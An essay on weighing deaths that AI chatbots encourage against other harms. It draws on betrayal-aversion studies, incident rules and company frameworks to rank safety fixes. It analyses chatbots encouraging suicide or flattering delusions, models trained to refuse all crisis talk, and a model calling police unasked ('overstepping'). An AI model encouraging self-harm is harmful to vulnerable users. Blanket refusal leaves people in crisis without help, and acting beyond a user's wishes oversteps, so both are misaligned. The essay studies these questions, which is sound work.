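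The only things left for a multiplier to represent are those that could differ while the number of deaths stayed the same, such as an intention to kill, a lie or a betrayal. Multiplication is poorly suited even to these. If a man tries for weeks to talk a friend into a fatal jump and fails, he has done something terrible, but he has added no deaths, and zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. The wrong in persuasion doesn't rise and fall with the number of deaths, so scaling that number can't capture it.

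### Adaptation and repetition

Two features of chatbots do give an official good reason to worry about them, and neither needs a moral weight.

A persuader can adapt to a precaution in a way that a cliff can't. If the younger man mentions a warning sign to a chatbot, it might tell him that the warning doesn't apply to a rider as good as he is. A precaution that halves the deaths at the cliff may therefore be much less effective against the chatbot. The official should estimate how much the cliff and the chatbot each raise the probability of harm with precautions in place, and not assume that the precautions work equally well on both.

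Adaptation can also make averages misleading. Suppose that 29,000 of the chatbot's 30,000 users would never act on their plans, whatever it told them. The other 1,000 are wavering, and encouragement raises their risk by 3 in 1,000. The total is still three deaths and the average increase in risk is still 1 in 10,000, but the increase for wavering users is 30 times the average. A company that tested its chatbot only on typical users would conclude that encouragement was harmless.

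Repetition matters because every copy of a chatbot shares its flaws. Suppose 1,000 men each ask a different friend about a dangerous jump every year, and each friend independently has a 1% chance of giving fatal advice. About ten men get fatal advice in a typical year. If all 1,000 men instead ask the same chatbot, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update makes it give fatal advice to everyone, the average is still ten a year. But all 1,000 men get the fatal advice in one year out of 100, and none do in the other years.

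A government could reasonably pay more to avoid the second pattern, since a sudden disaster leaves no time to learn from the early cases. But that argument is about correlated risk, and it applies equally to a faulty airbag or a contaminated medicine. Shared flaws are also easier to correct in one respect, because one update can fix every copy of a chatbot, while a thousand reckless friends would have to be spoken to individually.

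### Netting lives saved against lives lost

So far the official has counted only harm. Suppose another chatbot prevents eight deaths a year, by calming people in distress or getting them to call someone, and encourages three other people to their deaths. Without the chatbot, the eight would have died and the three would have lived. Netting, which means subtracting the harms a system prevents from the harms it causes, gives five fewer deaths a year.

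Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have a simple case for counting it this way. If the company withdraws the chatbot, three people who would have died will live, and eight who would have lived will die. Each of the eight matters as much as each of the three, even though nobody will ever identify them. The case is especially strong if a million users all run the same risks and can't know in advance who will be helped or harmed. The chatbot then lowers each user's chance of dying by 5 in a million, so each has a reason to want it.

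The opposing view is that saving some people does not cancel the wrongs done to those who died. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat society as if it were one person, who can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The three victims got nothing from the rescue of the eight. A surgeon who has saved eight patients through skill and killed three through carelessness can't justify the deaths to the three families by pointing to the eight. The argument from equal chances also fails if the risks are unequal. A chatbot might mainly help adults with mild depression and mainly harm people with delusions, who would then bear the risk for the first group's benefit.

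Much depends on what else the company could do. Below are four options, with imaginary figures for each.

| Option | Deaths prevented | Deaths encouraged | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the chatbot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it as it is | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Make it end every conversation about suicide | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Repair it so that it still helps but no longer encourages | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the company can afford to make the repair, it should, and nobody on either side of the argument has a reason to disagree. A company that defends an unrepaired chatbot by saying it saves five lives overall is comparing it with no chatbot, when it should be comparing it with a repaired one.

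The disagreement is real if no repair is available and the company has to choose between the present version and the one that ends conversations. Under plain netting, the present version is better by one life. A weight above 4/3 on the encouraged deaths reverses that, because it makes 8 − 3*w* less than 4. Withdrawing the chatbot altogether would be justified only if the weight exceeded 8/3, or about 2.67. Under an absolute limit, the company could not keep the present version even if it prevented 800 deaths.

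That last result is very hard to accept. Health authorities recommend vaccines that kill someone in rare cases, because those vaccines prevent far more deaths than they cause. Foot's driver may not run over one man to save five, but a vaccine maker doesn't know in advance whom it will harm, and nobody's death is a means of saving anyone else. The same is true of the chatbot. Some countries also compensate people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. So these countries count a vaccine's benefits against its harms when they decide whether to offer it, but not when they decide what they owe the people it injures.

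A similar division seems right for chatbots. The eight lives saved are a reason to keep the chatbot available, but they don't reduce what the company owes the three families. Those families may have a stronger claim than the families of vaccine patients, who usually receive a warning about side effects. Anyone who publishes a net figure should therefore also publish the number of lives saved and the number lost. A net saving of five could mean eight saved and three lost, or 1,005 saved and 1,000 lost, and a decent company would try much harder to fix the chatbot in the second case.

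### Premiums for bad deaths

Regulators already put a value on preventing deaths, so their practice offers some evidence about whether unequal weights make sense. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that amount the value of a statistical life. An American agency typically uses the same value for every cause of death. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, doesn't use a higher value for people killed by drunk drivers than for people killed by icy roads.

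There are exceptions. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, said in 2001 that it valued preventing a cancer death at twice its usual figure, because people would pay more to avoid dying that way. A factor of two would change the official's choice. But cancer often involves a long and painful illness, which is a harm in addition to the death, so at least part of the doubling reflects greater severity.

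In *Bad Deaths* (1997), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that people will pay extra to avoid deaths that they especially dread, that they cannot control, that come from risks they did not choose, or that fall unfairly on some groups. He thought some of these judgements rested on confusion and selective attention. He argued that few risks are wholly uncontrollable or involuntary, so the cost of controlling them is what matters.

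Giving extra weight to involuntary risks would not obviously favour victims of persuasion. The persuaded rider decided to jump, whereas the walker lost in fog never chose to go near the edge, so on the face of it her death should get the extra weight. The rider's death would get it only if lies or a mental crisis had left him with, in effect, less say than she had. A landowner who leaves a drop open beside a public path may well impose a less voluntary risk than a friend who gives bad advice.

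Sunstein accepted three reasons for special attention: large effects on other people, unusual pain before death, and unfair distribution. The first two are further harms, which the official can add to the count. Unfair distribution is more like a true weight, since it means caring more about a death because of who bears the risk. It is a reason to give a chatbot's victims some priority if they are mostly people who are already ill and isolated, and an equally good reason to start with the unfenced drops in the poorest districts.

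### What people will pay to avoid betrayal

Betrayal is a more promising basis for an extra weight, because many persuaders win a person's trust and then lead him into harm. In 2003, Koehler and Gershoff tested how people feel about betrayal by safety products. They asked participants to choose between two equally expensive cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the impact, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag as it opened. The second car was almost twice as safe, yet more than two thirds of participants chose the first. When people were asked to choose between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk with no mention of betrayal, they picked the lower one, so confusion about the numbers doesn't explain the result.

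Choosing the first car means accepting an extra percentage point of ordinary risk to avoid a hundredth of a point of airbag risk. Anyone who prefers it on these grounds has to treat a death caused by an airbag as more than 100 times as bad as a death from the crash. If the official gave persuaded deaths a weight just over 100, she would prevent three of them rather than keep 300 walkers from falling. Hardly anyone would endorse that policy after seeing the figures.

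Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, found a much smaller effect in an experiment with real money. Each decision-maker could take $10 for certain or a gamble that paid $15 if it went well and $8 if it went badly. They had to state the lowest chance of getting the $15 at which they would gamble. Someone who cared only about the average payout would say about 29%.

In the first version of the gamble, a random draw decided the outcome and affected only the decision-maker. In the second, the draw also set the payment to another person, who received $15 if the decision-maker did well and $22 if he did badly. In the third, the other person chose the outcome, and so could profit by betraying the decision-maker. The decision-maker's possible payoffs were the same in all three versions.

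| What settled the gamble | Decision-makers | Lowest acceptable chance of the good outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with nobody else affected | 25 | 37% |
| Chance, with a second person affected | 29 | 32% |
| The second person's choice | 31 | 54% |

People therefore demanded much better odds when the risk came from a person. If we assume they valued money in proportion to its amount, requiring a chance *p* means the bad outcome felt like a loss of 5*p*/(1 − *p*) dollars compared with the safe $10. That loss is $5.87 when a person could betray them and $2.35 when chance decided the outcome for them and a second person. The same loss therefore felt about 2.5 times as bad when it came from betrayal, or twice as bad compared with the version in which chance decided and nobody else was affected.

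Both ratios exceed the 1.67 that the official would need to justify fixing the chatbot first, but the evidence behind them is too limited to support that decision. The participants were students in the Boston area deciding about a few dollars of their own. Bohnet and Zeckhauser think other experiments support betrayal as the explanation, but they acknowledge that participants may have disliked giving up control, or the effort of judging whether a stranger was honest.

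Later studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether the effect exists. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, reported it in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* used a design meant to separate betrayal from an ordinary dislike of losses, which might have influenced earlier experiments, and still found a substantial effect. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, ran two studies with a total of 841 participants, who saw the same chance of winning in the trust game and in the lottery. Participants were more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery. Fetchenhauer and colleagues suggest that people feel uneasy about signalling distrust, so they trust others even when they doubt them.

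### Values or errors

If aversion to betrayal is real, the official needs to know whether it expresses something people value or a mistake they would correct. *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) gives some evidence for the second view. In five further studies, people became more willing to choose the safer product when the researchers dampened their emotional reaction, for instance by showing the risks in pictures. The aversion also shrank when the product failed to act instead of actively causing harm, and when people chose for somebody else.

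An aversion that shrinks when people see the risks more clearly looks more like an error than a settled value, but Koehler and Gershoff have defended it as potentially reasonable. An airbag that kills a driver who would have survived can destroy a family's trust in manufacturers and safety agencies and leave them feeling generally less secure. People who avoid such airbags may be taking those consequences into account.

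These consequences may be serious, but they are further harms that we can estimate. If news about a chatbot that encouraged suicides made other people too suspicious to use a crisis service, some of them might die. The official should add those deaths to the chatbot's total, but she would then need another reason to multiply the total as well.

The remainder is a plain dislike of being betrayed. People are entitled to act on that dislike when only their own safety is at stake, just as they may pay more for a car in a colour they like. But the official is deciding about other people's safety, and extra walkers would die because of a preference they may not share. People show less of this aversion when they choose for others, which suggests that many of them already see the difference.

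Even if betrayal justifies extra weight, that weight would apply to some harms from passive hazards and miss some harms caused by persuasion. An airbag can betray a person's trust without persuading anyone. If a landowner promises a walker that a fence is safe and it gives way when she leans on it, the extra weight would apply even though the fence is a passive hazard. It would not apply when a stranger goads a man into jumping, because the man never trusted him.

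Bohnet and Zeckhauser suggest that the harm done by betrayal may help explain why the law treats intentional wrongs more strictly than accidents, since people might otherwise be too wary to deal with one another. That is a good argument for punishing betrayal to deter it, but not for giving a victim's death extra weight.

### Incident registers and company thresholds

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights. Under this definition, a suicide that a chatbot encouraged and a death caused by a driverless car would each count as one incident.

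The OECD also counts "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. These are not the same as passive hazards. If a chatbot urges a man to jump and he goes home instead, that would be an AI hazard, even though the chatbot acted as a persuader.

These definitions contain no multiplier, but the OECD's method of collecting cases could easily add one. Its monitor relies on news reports, which language models sort into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Suppose journalists report 90% of deaths linked to a chatbot's encouragement but only 50% of deaths from other AI failures. Each death linked to persuasion would then count, on average, 1.8 times as much as another death. In the official's example, the three deaths from persuasion would produce an average of 2.7 reports and the five others 2.5, so persuasion would rank higher even though nobody had decided to give it more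 weight. The OECD acknowledges that its cases are probably only a subset of the total.

The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words, defining a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health or certain other damage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that the harm can happen through another person's decision, as when faulty image analysis leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Under the guidance, the system is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have occurred without the system's failure.

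That test is looser than the one for added harm. If a man would have killed himself a month later anyway, his death as it happened still depended on the chatbot, so it would be reportable. Adding up reports would therefore overstate the number of deaths the systems added. The draft also excludes harm from users' wrong and unexpected use of a system, but it includes misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It would be hard for a company to argue that it didn't expect some users to talk to a chatbot about suicide.

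The Act requires a provider to report a death within 10 days of learning of it, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, and most other serious incidents within 15 days. The deadlines depend on the kind of harm, not on whether the system persuaded anyone.

The draft covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it leaves out many general chatbots. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The limits of these duties are still uncertain. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes a company filing a report that the Act may not have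 required. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act, which Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls more cosmetic than real.

Unlike incident registers, which record past harm, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers harm that could happen. Developers who sign this voluntary code, published in July 2025, must assess four kinds of large-scale risk from their most capable models. One is harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The others are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control. The code therefore treats persuasion separately from supplying people with dangerous means, but doesn't rank either above the other.

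Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The word "additional" ties the threshold to added harm rather than to persuasion as such.

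OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and the ability of models to act on their own. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. To be tracked under the 2025 version, a capability had to create a plausible and measurable risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

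| Scheme | What it covers | Treatment of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Harmful or nearly harmful events in the news | Same as other routes to the same harm |
| EU incident reports | Serious harm from certain AI systems | Same as other routes to the same harm |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Large-scale risks from capable models | One of four categories |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Dangerous capabilities | Its own threshold, as other capabilities have |
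| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Dangerous capabilities | No longer tracked |

None of these schemes gives a death extra weight because someone encouraged it. The two company frameworks work more like limits, since a model that crosses a threshold is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards whatever its benefits, but those limits are for catastrophes. The chatbot in the official's example, with three deaths a year, would fall far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm, and so would the unfenced drops if a machine had dug them. OpenAI handles conversations about suicide through its ordinary safety testing, so removing persuasion from the framework did not give such deaths a weight of zero.

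## What to fix first when designing an AI system

A company has limited money and engineers for ordinary safety work, so it has to decide which of its chatbot's faults to fix first. It can stop the system encouraging harm, limit the dangerous information it supplies, teach it to notice a user in danger and respond well, or have it alert someone outside the conversation.

| Task | At the quarry | What the company is doing |
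|---|---|---|
| Stop encouragement | The chatbot no longer tells the younger man that he is ready | Avoiding doing harm |
| Limit information | It declines to work out the speed he needs | Avoiding enabling harm |
| Notice and respond | It picks up that he is grieving and hasn't slept, and urges him to wait | Preventing harm |
| Alert someone | A friend or an emergency service hears about his plan | Preventing harm |

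"Enabling" here means making another person's act possible, as it does in writing on complicity. Calling the first task "avoiding doing harm" fits Quinn's test. It also fits Woollard's, unless the younger man's own choice breaks the sequence.

The tasks overlap. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose has only supplied information, but she doesn't know the risk she is taking, so the company looks more like the man who dug the pit than like the shop. An otherwise harmless answer can also be dangerous if the system misses a warning sign. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says he has lost his job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary household item (OpenAI, 2025). Naming a shop would normally be harmless, but simply doing so here counts as a violation because the context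 suggests that he may be suicidal.

### An invented budget

Suppose a company can afford only one of the first three tasks this year, and all three cost the same. (Alerting comes later, since a system can't alert anyone to a danger it hasn't detected.) If the company does nothing, twelve people will die.

| Task funded | Deaths averted | Score if encouraged deaths count double | Deaths that still happen |
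|---|---|---|---|
| Stop encouragement | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Limit information | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Notice and respond | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If all deaths count equally, stopping encouragement ranks last among the fixes. If encouraged deaths count double, it ranks first, but two more people die when the company follows that ranking than if it had limited information instead. A weight between 4/3 and 5/3 would only move stopping encouragement to second place.

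The company would then owe an explanation to the five people it could have protected. It might say that the other three would have died because of its chatbot's own words. The five could reply that the chatbot's words caused their deaths too, since it gave them, or their attackers, the information they needed. The company has a better answer for the four people whose distress the system missed, because they would have died even if the chatbot had never existed.

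Scanlon's later moral theory asks whether we can justify a principle to each person it affects. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues that someone who can save either one stranger or two should save the two, because otherwise the second person's life would make no difference to the decision. In the budget example, three of the five lives balance the three encouraged deaths, and two are left over. A weight of 2 implies that the encouraged people have claims to protection so much stronger than the others' that together they outweigh those two lives as well. It is hard to see why they would. All eight people want to avoid dying, and the encouraged users may have known more about the risk than someone shot by a stranger.

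But unlike the official choosing between quarries and chatbots, who had built neither, the company built its chatbot. If it knows the chatbot will talk three people into dying next year, it has a special reason to stop it, just as the poisoner must warn her victim before she rescues strangers. This is the best moral argument for ranking the first task above the third. It is a weaker argument for ranking the first above the second, because the company's product also supplied the information.

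It is also odd for a company to say its budget is fixed. The official has to work with whatever the legislature gives her, but the company chose how much to spend on safety, and it could also switch off a feature it can't afford to make safe. Before telling five families that there was only enough money for one repair, it should be able to explain why.

### How Anthropic ranks harms

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, ranks harms partly by how they come about. It treats direct harms as generally worse than "facilitated harms that occur via the free actions of a third party". It also generally holds what Claude does without instructions to a higher standard than what Claude does at the request of a user or an operator (a business that builds on Claude).

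A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative is more culpable than one who does it on the client's instructions. All four may still have behaved wrongly.

The document then lists factors that affect how much weight a possible harm should get. Four are already in the formula for added harm: how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, how severe and reversible it would be, and how much difference Claude's help would make, which may be little if the information is freely available. The other factors are whether Claude is the proximate cause, whether the person at risk consented, how responsible Claude is (less so if somebody deceived it), and how vulnerable the people involved are. Vulnerability partly overlaps with likelihood,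 since vulnerable people are easier to harm.

Anthropic weighs harms partly by how they come about, although it gives no numbers. This weighting applies when Claude decides what to write, so it is a version of the conduct claim, like a doctor's rule against harming her own patients. It doesn't follow that Anthropic's engineers should use the same weighting to choose which fault to repair, just as a health minister couldn't use the doctor's rule to decide which hospital to build.

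Encouragement is hard to place in this ranking. It resembles a direct harm because Claude itself writes the encouraging sentence. Askell and colleagues say they don't want Claude to make harmful statements and, separately, that they don't want it to help people who are trying to cause harm. Yet the harm comes about through someone's free action, as it does with the lockpicking class. In a case of self-harm, that person is the user, not a third party. The explanation of proximate cause contrasts causing harm directly with assisting a human who does harm, and urging someone to act doesn't quite fit either category.

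The second comparison helps more. If the younger man only asks how long the run-up is and the chatbot adds that he will regret backing out, the encouragement is uninstructed and has to meet the higher standard. If he asks for a pep talk, the encouragement is instructed, which makes the chatbot's part less serious. But that would be a poor excuse if he had also said he didn't care whether he survived.

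When the user is the one at risk, he consents to the danger in some sense, which favors respecting his choice. But the crisis that makes him consent also makes him vulnerable, which favors protecting him. For adults who want to do something legal but very dangerous, the document says that Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. That seems right for an experienced rider who has measured the jump. The older rider's mistake was to cheer him on, and Claude can respect his decision without doing that.

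Anthropic's honesty rules cover part of the gap. Claude should never manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. It would break that rule by telling a man who is hesitating to jump that tonight is his last chance. But only the rules on harm could exclude a calm, truthful case for jumping.

Encouraging suicide is not among the document's "hard constraints", the short list of things Claude must never do. Those cover catastrophic acts, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and a few other flagrant wrongs, such as producing sexual abuse material involving children. Askell and colleagues explain that the list doesn't include everything Claude should never do, and that they mainly rely on Claude's judgement. A rule against urging a suicidal person to die would still be a good candidate for the list, because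 it is hard to think of a case in which breaking it would be right.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* dates from 21 January 2026. In late November, its web page still opened with almost the same preface and had no revision notice, so the ranking of harms has probably not changed.

### OpenAI's rules on self-harm, violence and flattery

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. In the October 2025 Spec, it forbids its models to "encourage or enable self-harm" and makes this a "root" rule, which neither developers nor users can override. The rule ranks neither encouraging nor enabling above the other. The rules against supplying dangerous instructions and against helping with or encouraging crime are also root rules.

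OpenAI's rules on violence come close to treating help as a form of encouragement. The model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but it must refuse if the user says he wants to build the bomb and needs to know how much explosive to buy, even though the formula is in school textbooks. OpenAI explains that helping someone who has declared an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse it. Similarly, Anthropic's document says Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but should refuse if the user says he wants to kill his sister with it.

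Refusing to give the formula will rarely prevent a death, since the user can look it up. The rule makes more sense as a way to avoid encouraging the user, because a cheerful answer would treat the plan as normal.

When a user says only that he wants to shoot someone, OpenAI wants the model to suggest talking to someone he trusts or finding professional support. OpenAI considers a bare refusal a minor fault and offering advice on getting a gun a violation.

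Flattery matters here because a chatbot that agrees with everything will sooner or later agree with a dangerous plan. OpenAI's Spec tells its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. This matters most with delusions, where the Spec says a model should acknowledge what a user feels without endorsing an unfounded belief that could cause him distress. For example, if he thinks newsreaders are broadcasting messages to him, the model can say that this sounds stressful, but it should not help him list the newsreaders' motives.

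OpenAI has since revised the Spec. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current version, announced on 29 October in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance under five values, which ask a model to follow what people really intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Minimizing harm means keeping to firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

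That definition clearly covers encouragement, because a reply's effect on a wavering user is foreseeable. It also covers supplying information, and perhaps staying silent, but it gives no reason to consider one route to harm worse than another.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged from the old version and the two documents similar in philosophy and practice, so the detailed rules from 2025 are probably still a good guide. But he noticed that OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm when it explains what root rules are for, and he thinks this is a mistake. OpenAI also warns in the new text that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it. A model should point out what a user may have overlooked, such as why he might regret sending an angry email, but leave the decision to him. If it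 treated the younger man that way, it would question his run-up but not forbid the jump.

### The cost of silence and refusal

A company that penalises its AI system only for active harm pushes it towards saying nothing. Suppose engineers test two models on 1,000 conversations with people in danger. The first helps 300 people and encourages five to go ahead, while the second refuses to talk to anyone. If the engineers subtract a point for each encouraging reply and give no credit for help, the first model scores −5 and the second 0, so they release the second.

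If the engineers gave one point for each person helped, the first model would win unless they deducted more than 60 points for each encouraging reply. They currently give no credit for help, which in effect makes that ratio infinite. A high ratio could be reasonable, because one bad reply might lead to a death, while many good ones only comfort somebody, but the engineers should choose it deliberately.

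Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raised a similar problem for moral theory in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021). Driving to the shops holds up other people for a few seconds, which changes when strangers meet and which children they conceive. Those children go on to affect many more lives, so over the centuries the trip will almost certainly hasten some deaths and delay others. Suppose it causes 100 early deaths and prevents 100. If doing harm weighs twice as much as preventing it, the trip scores −100 and staying at home scores 0. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything we do, so anyone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing seems to have a duty to do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill present this as a difficulty for the doctrine, not as a recommendation to do less.

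The philosopher Charlotte Unruh replied that the stronger objection to doing harm does not extend to such remote and indirect effects. The driver has not, in the doctrine's sense, harmed the people who die centuries later.

Her reply seems right about the shopping trip. The driver can't know whom her trip will hurt or whether staying at home would be any safer, so the risk can't help her decide. The older rider, however, knows what his words encourage and who will be hurt if they work. This difference is a better reason to excuse the driver than the fact that other people's choices come between her trip and the harm, since that would excuse persuaders too.

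Unruh's reply doesn't solve the chatbot company's problem, which is immediate. The company can foresee that if its system talks to people in crisis, a few conversations will go badly next week. Unlike any person, it can also have the system refuse every such conversation. Askell and colleagues point out that refusing is always compatible with Claude's hard constraints, because these limit what Claude does and do not set goals for it to promote. If all of Claude's rules were of this kind, Claude could follow them perfectly by never answering anyone. Askell and colleagues also accept the unattractive result that Claude may not undermine human oversight even to prevent someone else's far more dangerous attack.

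Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. When a life is at risk, Claude should by default refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever an operator wants and even if it can't go into more detail. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic lets Claude end conversations with persistently abusive users, but not if a user seems at risk of harming themselves or others.

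In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI similarly says that a model should never change the subject or quit when a user is discussing their mental health. Naming a helpline is not always enough. OpenAI marks as a violation one reply that tells a suicidal user that the model is not a therapist, encourages him to find one, and names a national helpline. OpenAI also wants its models to speak up unprompted in some emergencies. A model violates the Spec if it stays silent when black smoke starts coming from a pan during a video call with a user. It also violates the Spec if it shouts a warning when the user has only stepped away from a lit stove.

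That last example shows why the third task is harder than the first. A system can always avoid encouraging suicide, but one that must notice danger will sometimes miss it and sometimes interrupt people who are safe. Users would also learn to ignore real warnings if they saw too many false ones.

Refusal may do more than allow harm. If a woman has talked to a chatbot every night for months and it cuts her off on her worst night, the company has taken away something she relied on, like a landowner who removes a fence his neighbours trusted.

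### Alerting someone outside

Alerting the police does the most to prevent harm, but a mistaken report harms the user more than an unnecessary helpline number would. OpenAI is wary of letting a model alert the police by itself. In one example, a user reports a stranger lingering outside the house and the model replies that it is contacting the police, which OpenAI labels "overstepping". The model should tell the user to call instead. That works when the user is frightened of someone else, but a user who is planning an attack will not report himself, so someone at the company has to decide whether to call the police. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are partly about such a decision.

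Alerts may also undo some of the good that listening does. In the budget example, a chatbot that notices danger and responds well averts four deaths. If one of the four people it would have saved stopped confiding in it for fear of a report, and died as a result, alerts would have to avert more than one other death to be worthwhile. A company could reduce the loss by telling users in advance what it will report and by reporting only serious and specific threats.

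### The practical case for starting with encouragement

Even if encouraged deaths get no extra weight, there are good practical reasons to deal with encouragement early.

The first reason is that the company controls what its own system says, so it doesn't have to find dangerous users or persuade anyone to call a helpline. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that one update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards. That is a large improvement, although not all of those replies encouraged harm. Control is also incomplete. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow its new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

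Second, hardly anyone loses anything if a chatbot stops urging suicidal people to die. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. If the message says the sender wants to die tonight, almost none of them would be better off with encouragement. But most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix are curious or want to be safe, and the answer protects them.

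This advantage shrinks as the rule gets broader. People often want encouragement to do risky things, and a chatbot that always tried to dissuade climbers from climbing would be useless to them. Novelists need characters who give terrible advice. A sensible rule would cover suicide, self-harm, violence, and dangerous plans where the user seems to be in crisis or badly mistaken about the risk.

Removing encouragement also withholds no information. The younger man can still learn how far it is across the quarry, and he may learn more if the chatbot stops telling him the distance is nothing. Limits on information, by contrast, affect everyone who asks. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would narrow ChatGPT's answers about weapons and security systems for users it classifies as teenagers, even in chats that seem harmless (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and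 Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026). Some of the new limits apply at any age (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). The limits may well prevent an attack, but a teenager writing a school essay on a historical battle could get a worse answer.

Companies have a less respectable reason to start with encouragement. A chatbot that encouraged harm looks terrible in a newspaper, while one that failed to notice something is less likely to make the news. Anthropic's document openly counts legal and reputational damage to Anthropic among the harms Claude's actions can cause, but it also says that Claude should not generally privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help people. A planner should likewise be suspicious of a priority that happens to protect the company.

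### When another task should come first

If the estimates of three, five and four deaths already allow for cost and for the chance that a repair fails, they already account for ease of control, and counting it again would be a mistake. They don't include the loss to people who ask innocent questions, but that loss would have to be very large to outweigh two lives. So if the estimates do allow for cost and failed repairs, the company should limit information first.

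Companies rarely face this all-or-nothing choice, because they can split their budgets. Suppose half the budget would stop the encouragement completely and avert all three deaths, while the other half, spent on limiting information, would avert three of the five deaths that the full budget could. Splitting the money this way averts six deaths, one more than spending everything on information. Encouragement then gets funded because it is cheap to fix, even if its harms get no extra weight.

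One project may also serve two purposes. OpenAI's update was meant both to reduce bad replies and to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards support. In the example, a project that stopped encouragement and improved the response to danger would avert seven deaths. It would save more lives for the money than limiting information if it cost less than 1.4 times as much.

The order of fixes should also change as the work proceeds. If an update cuts the deaths caused by a chatbot's encouragement from twelve a year to three, the remaining three may be the hardest to prevent. A company that started by reducing harmful encouragement could then be right to spend its money on detecting distress that its system still misses.
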